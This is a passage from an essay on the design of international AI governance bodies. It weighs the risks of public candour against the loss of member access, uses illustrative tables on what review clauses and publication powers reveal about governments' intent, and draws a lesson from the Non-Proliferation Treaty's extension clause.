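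A body that criticizes its members publicly may also lose them to a less demanding one. A government that dislikes criticism from the UN panel could put its effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which requires little of its members. Universal membership is the UN's main advantage, so its officials have reason to be careful about which governments they criticize by name.

Whether candour does more good than harm depends on how much false reassurance there is to remove. In the model's example, demand would otherwise arrive after 48 months on average. Suppose that candour halves the reassurance effect, but the resulting loss of access removes six months of useful preparation.

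| | Without candour | With candour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reassurance (*r* falls from 0.4 to 0.2) | 14 months later | No change in timing |
| Weak reassurance (*r* falls from 0.04 to 0.02) | 16 months sooner | 11 months sooner |

The figures are invented, like the model's others, but they show that candour can backfire. Candour brings action forward by 14 months where reassurance is strong, but delays it by five months where reassurance is weak, because access then matters more. Reassurance was weak in most of the later experiments with real companies. That favours forms of candour that put little access at risk, such as a clear statement of what testers did not check, over public accusations against a developer.

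### What a missing feature reveals

Governments that want a body to help them avoid stronger action will refuse strict deadlines, named duties and a requirement to publish refusals. A sceptic can therefore argue that a lack of these features shows what governments intended but does not itself cause delay. Adding a review clause to a body that its founders meant to be useless would change little.

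This is a serious objection to treating design as a cause, and a missing feature is also poor evidence of intent. Floridi accepts that a weak declaration looks the same whether governments failed to agree or deliberately avoided rules. In a forum that works by consensus, the text mostly reflects what the least willing member would accept. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue aim for a roadmap with a common testing framework and disclosure thresholds. The July session produced only a summary by its co-chairs, though many of the governments there may have wanted more.

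A feature is more informative if a government with bad intentions would find it hard to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that half of weak bodies are sincere first steps and half are substitutes meant to delay stronger action.

| Feature | Share of first steps that have it | Share of decoys that have it | Chance that a body with it is a first step | Chance that a body without it is a first step |
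|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review clause | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Power to publish refusals without consent | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Opponents of a forest treaty could accept a review because they could still block any new mandate later, so a review clause is weak evidence of intent. A power to publish refusals is much stronger evidence when a body has it. Its absence is weak evidence in this example, since most sincere bodies lack it too.

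A treaty's design can also have effects that its negotiators did not intend. When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Italy and some other countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them permanently. The treaty therefore required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995, countries without nuclear weapons used that decision to win the promise of a comprehensive test ban. The motives of the 1960s negotiators cannot fully explain this result, because later governments used the clause for a different purpose.

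The clause gave those countries leverage because the nuclear powers badly wanted to keep the treaty. A sunset clause on the UN's AI Dialogue would put little pressure on the United States, which opposes global governance and might be glad to see the Dialogue end. Such a clause would work better in an arrangement that reluctant governments value, such as a channel for incident warnings or a licence to sell in a large market. Britain may soon have a chance to try this. According to The National, it wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", whose members could adopt strict conditions without first getting every government to agree.
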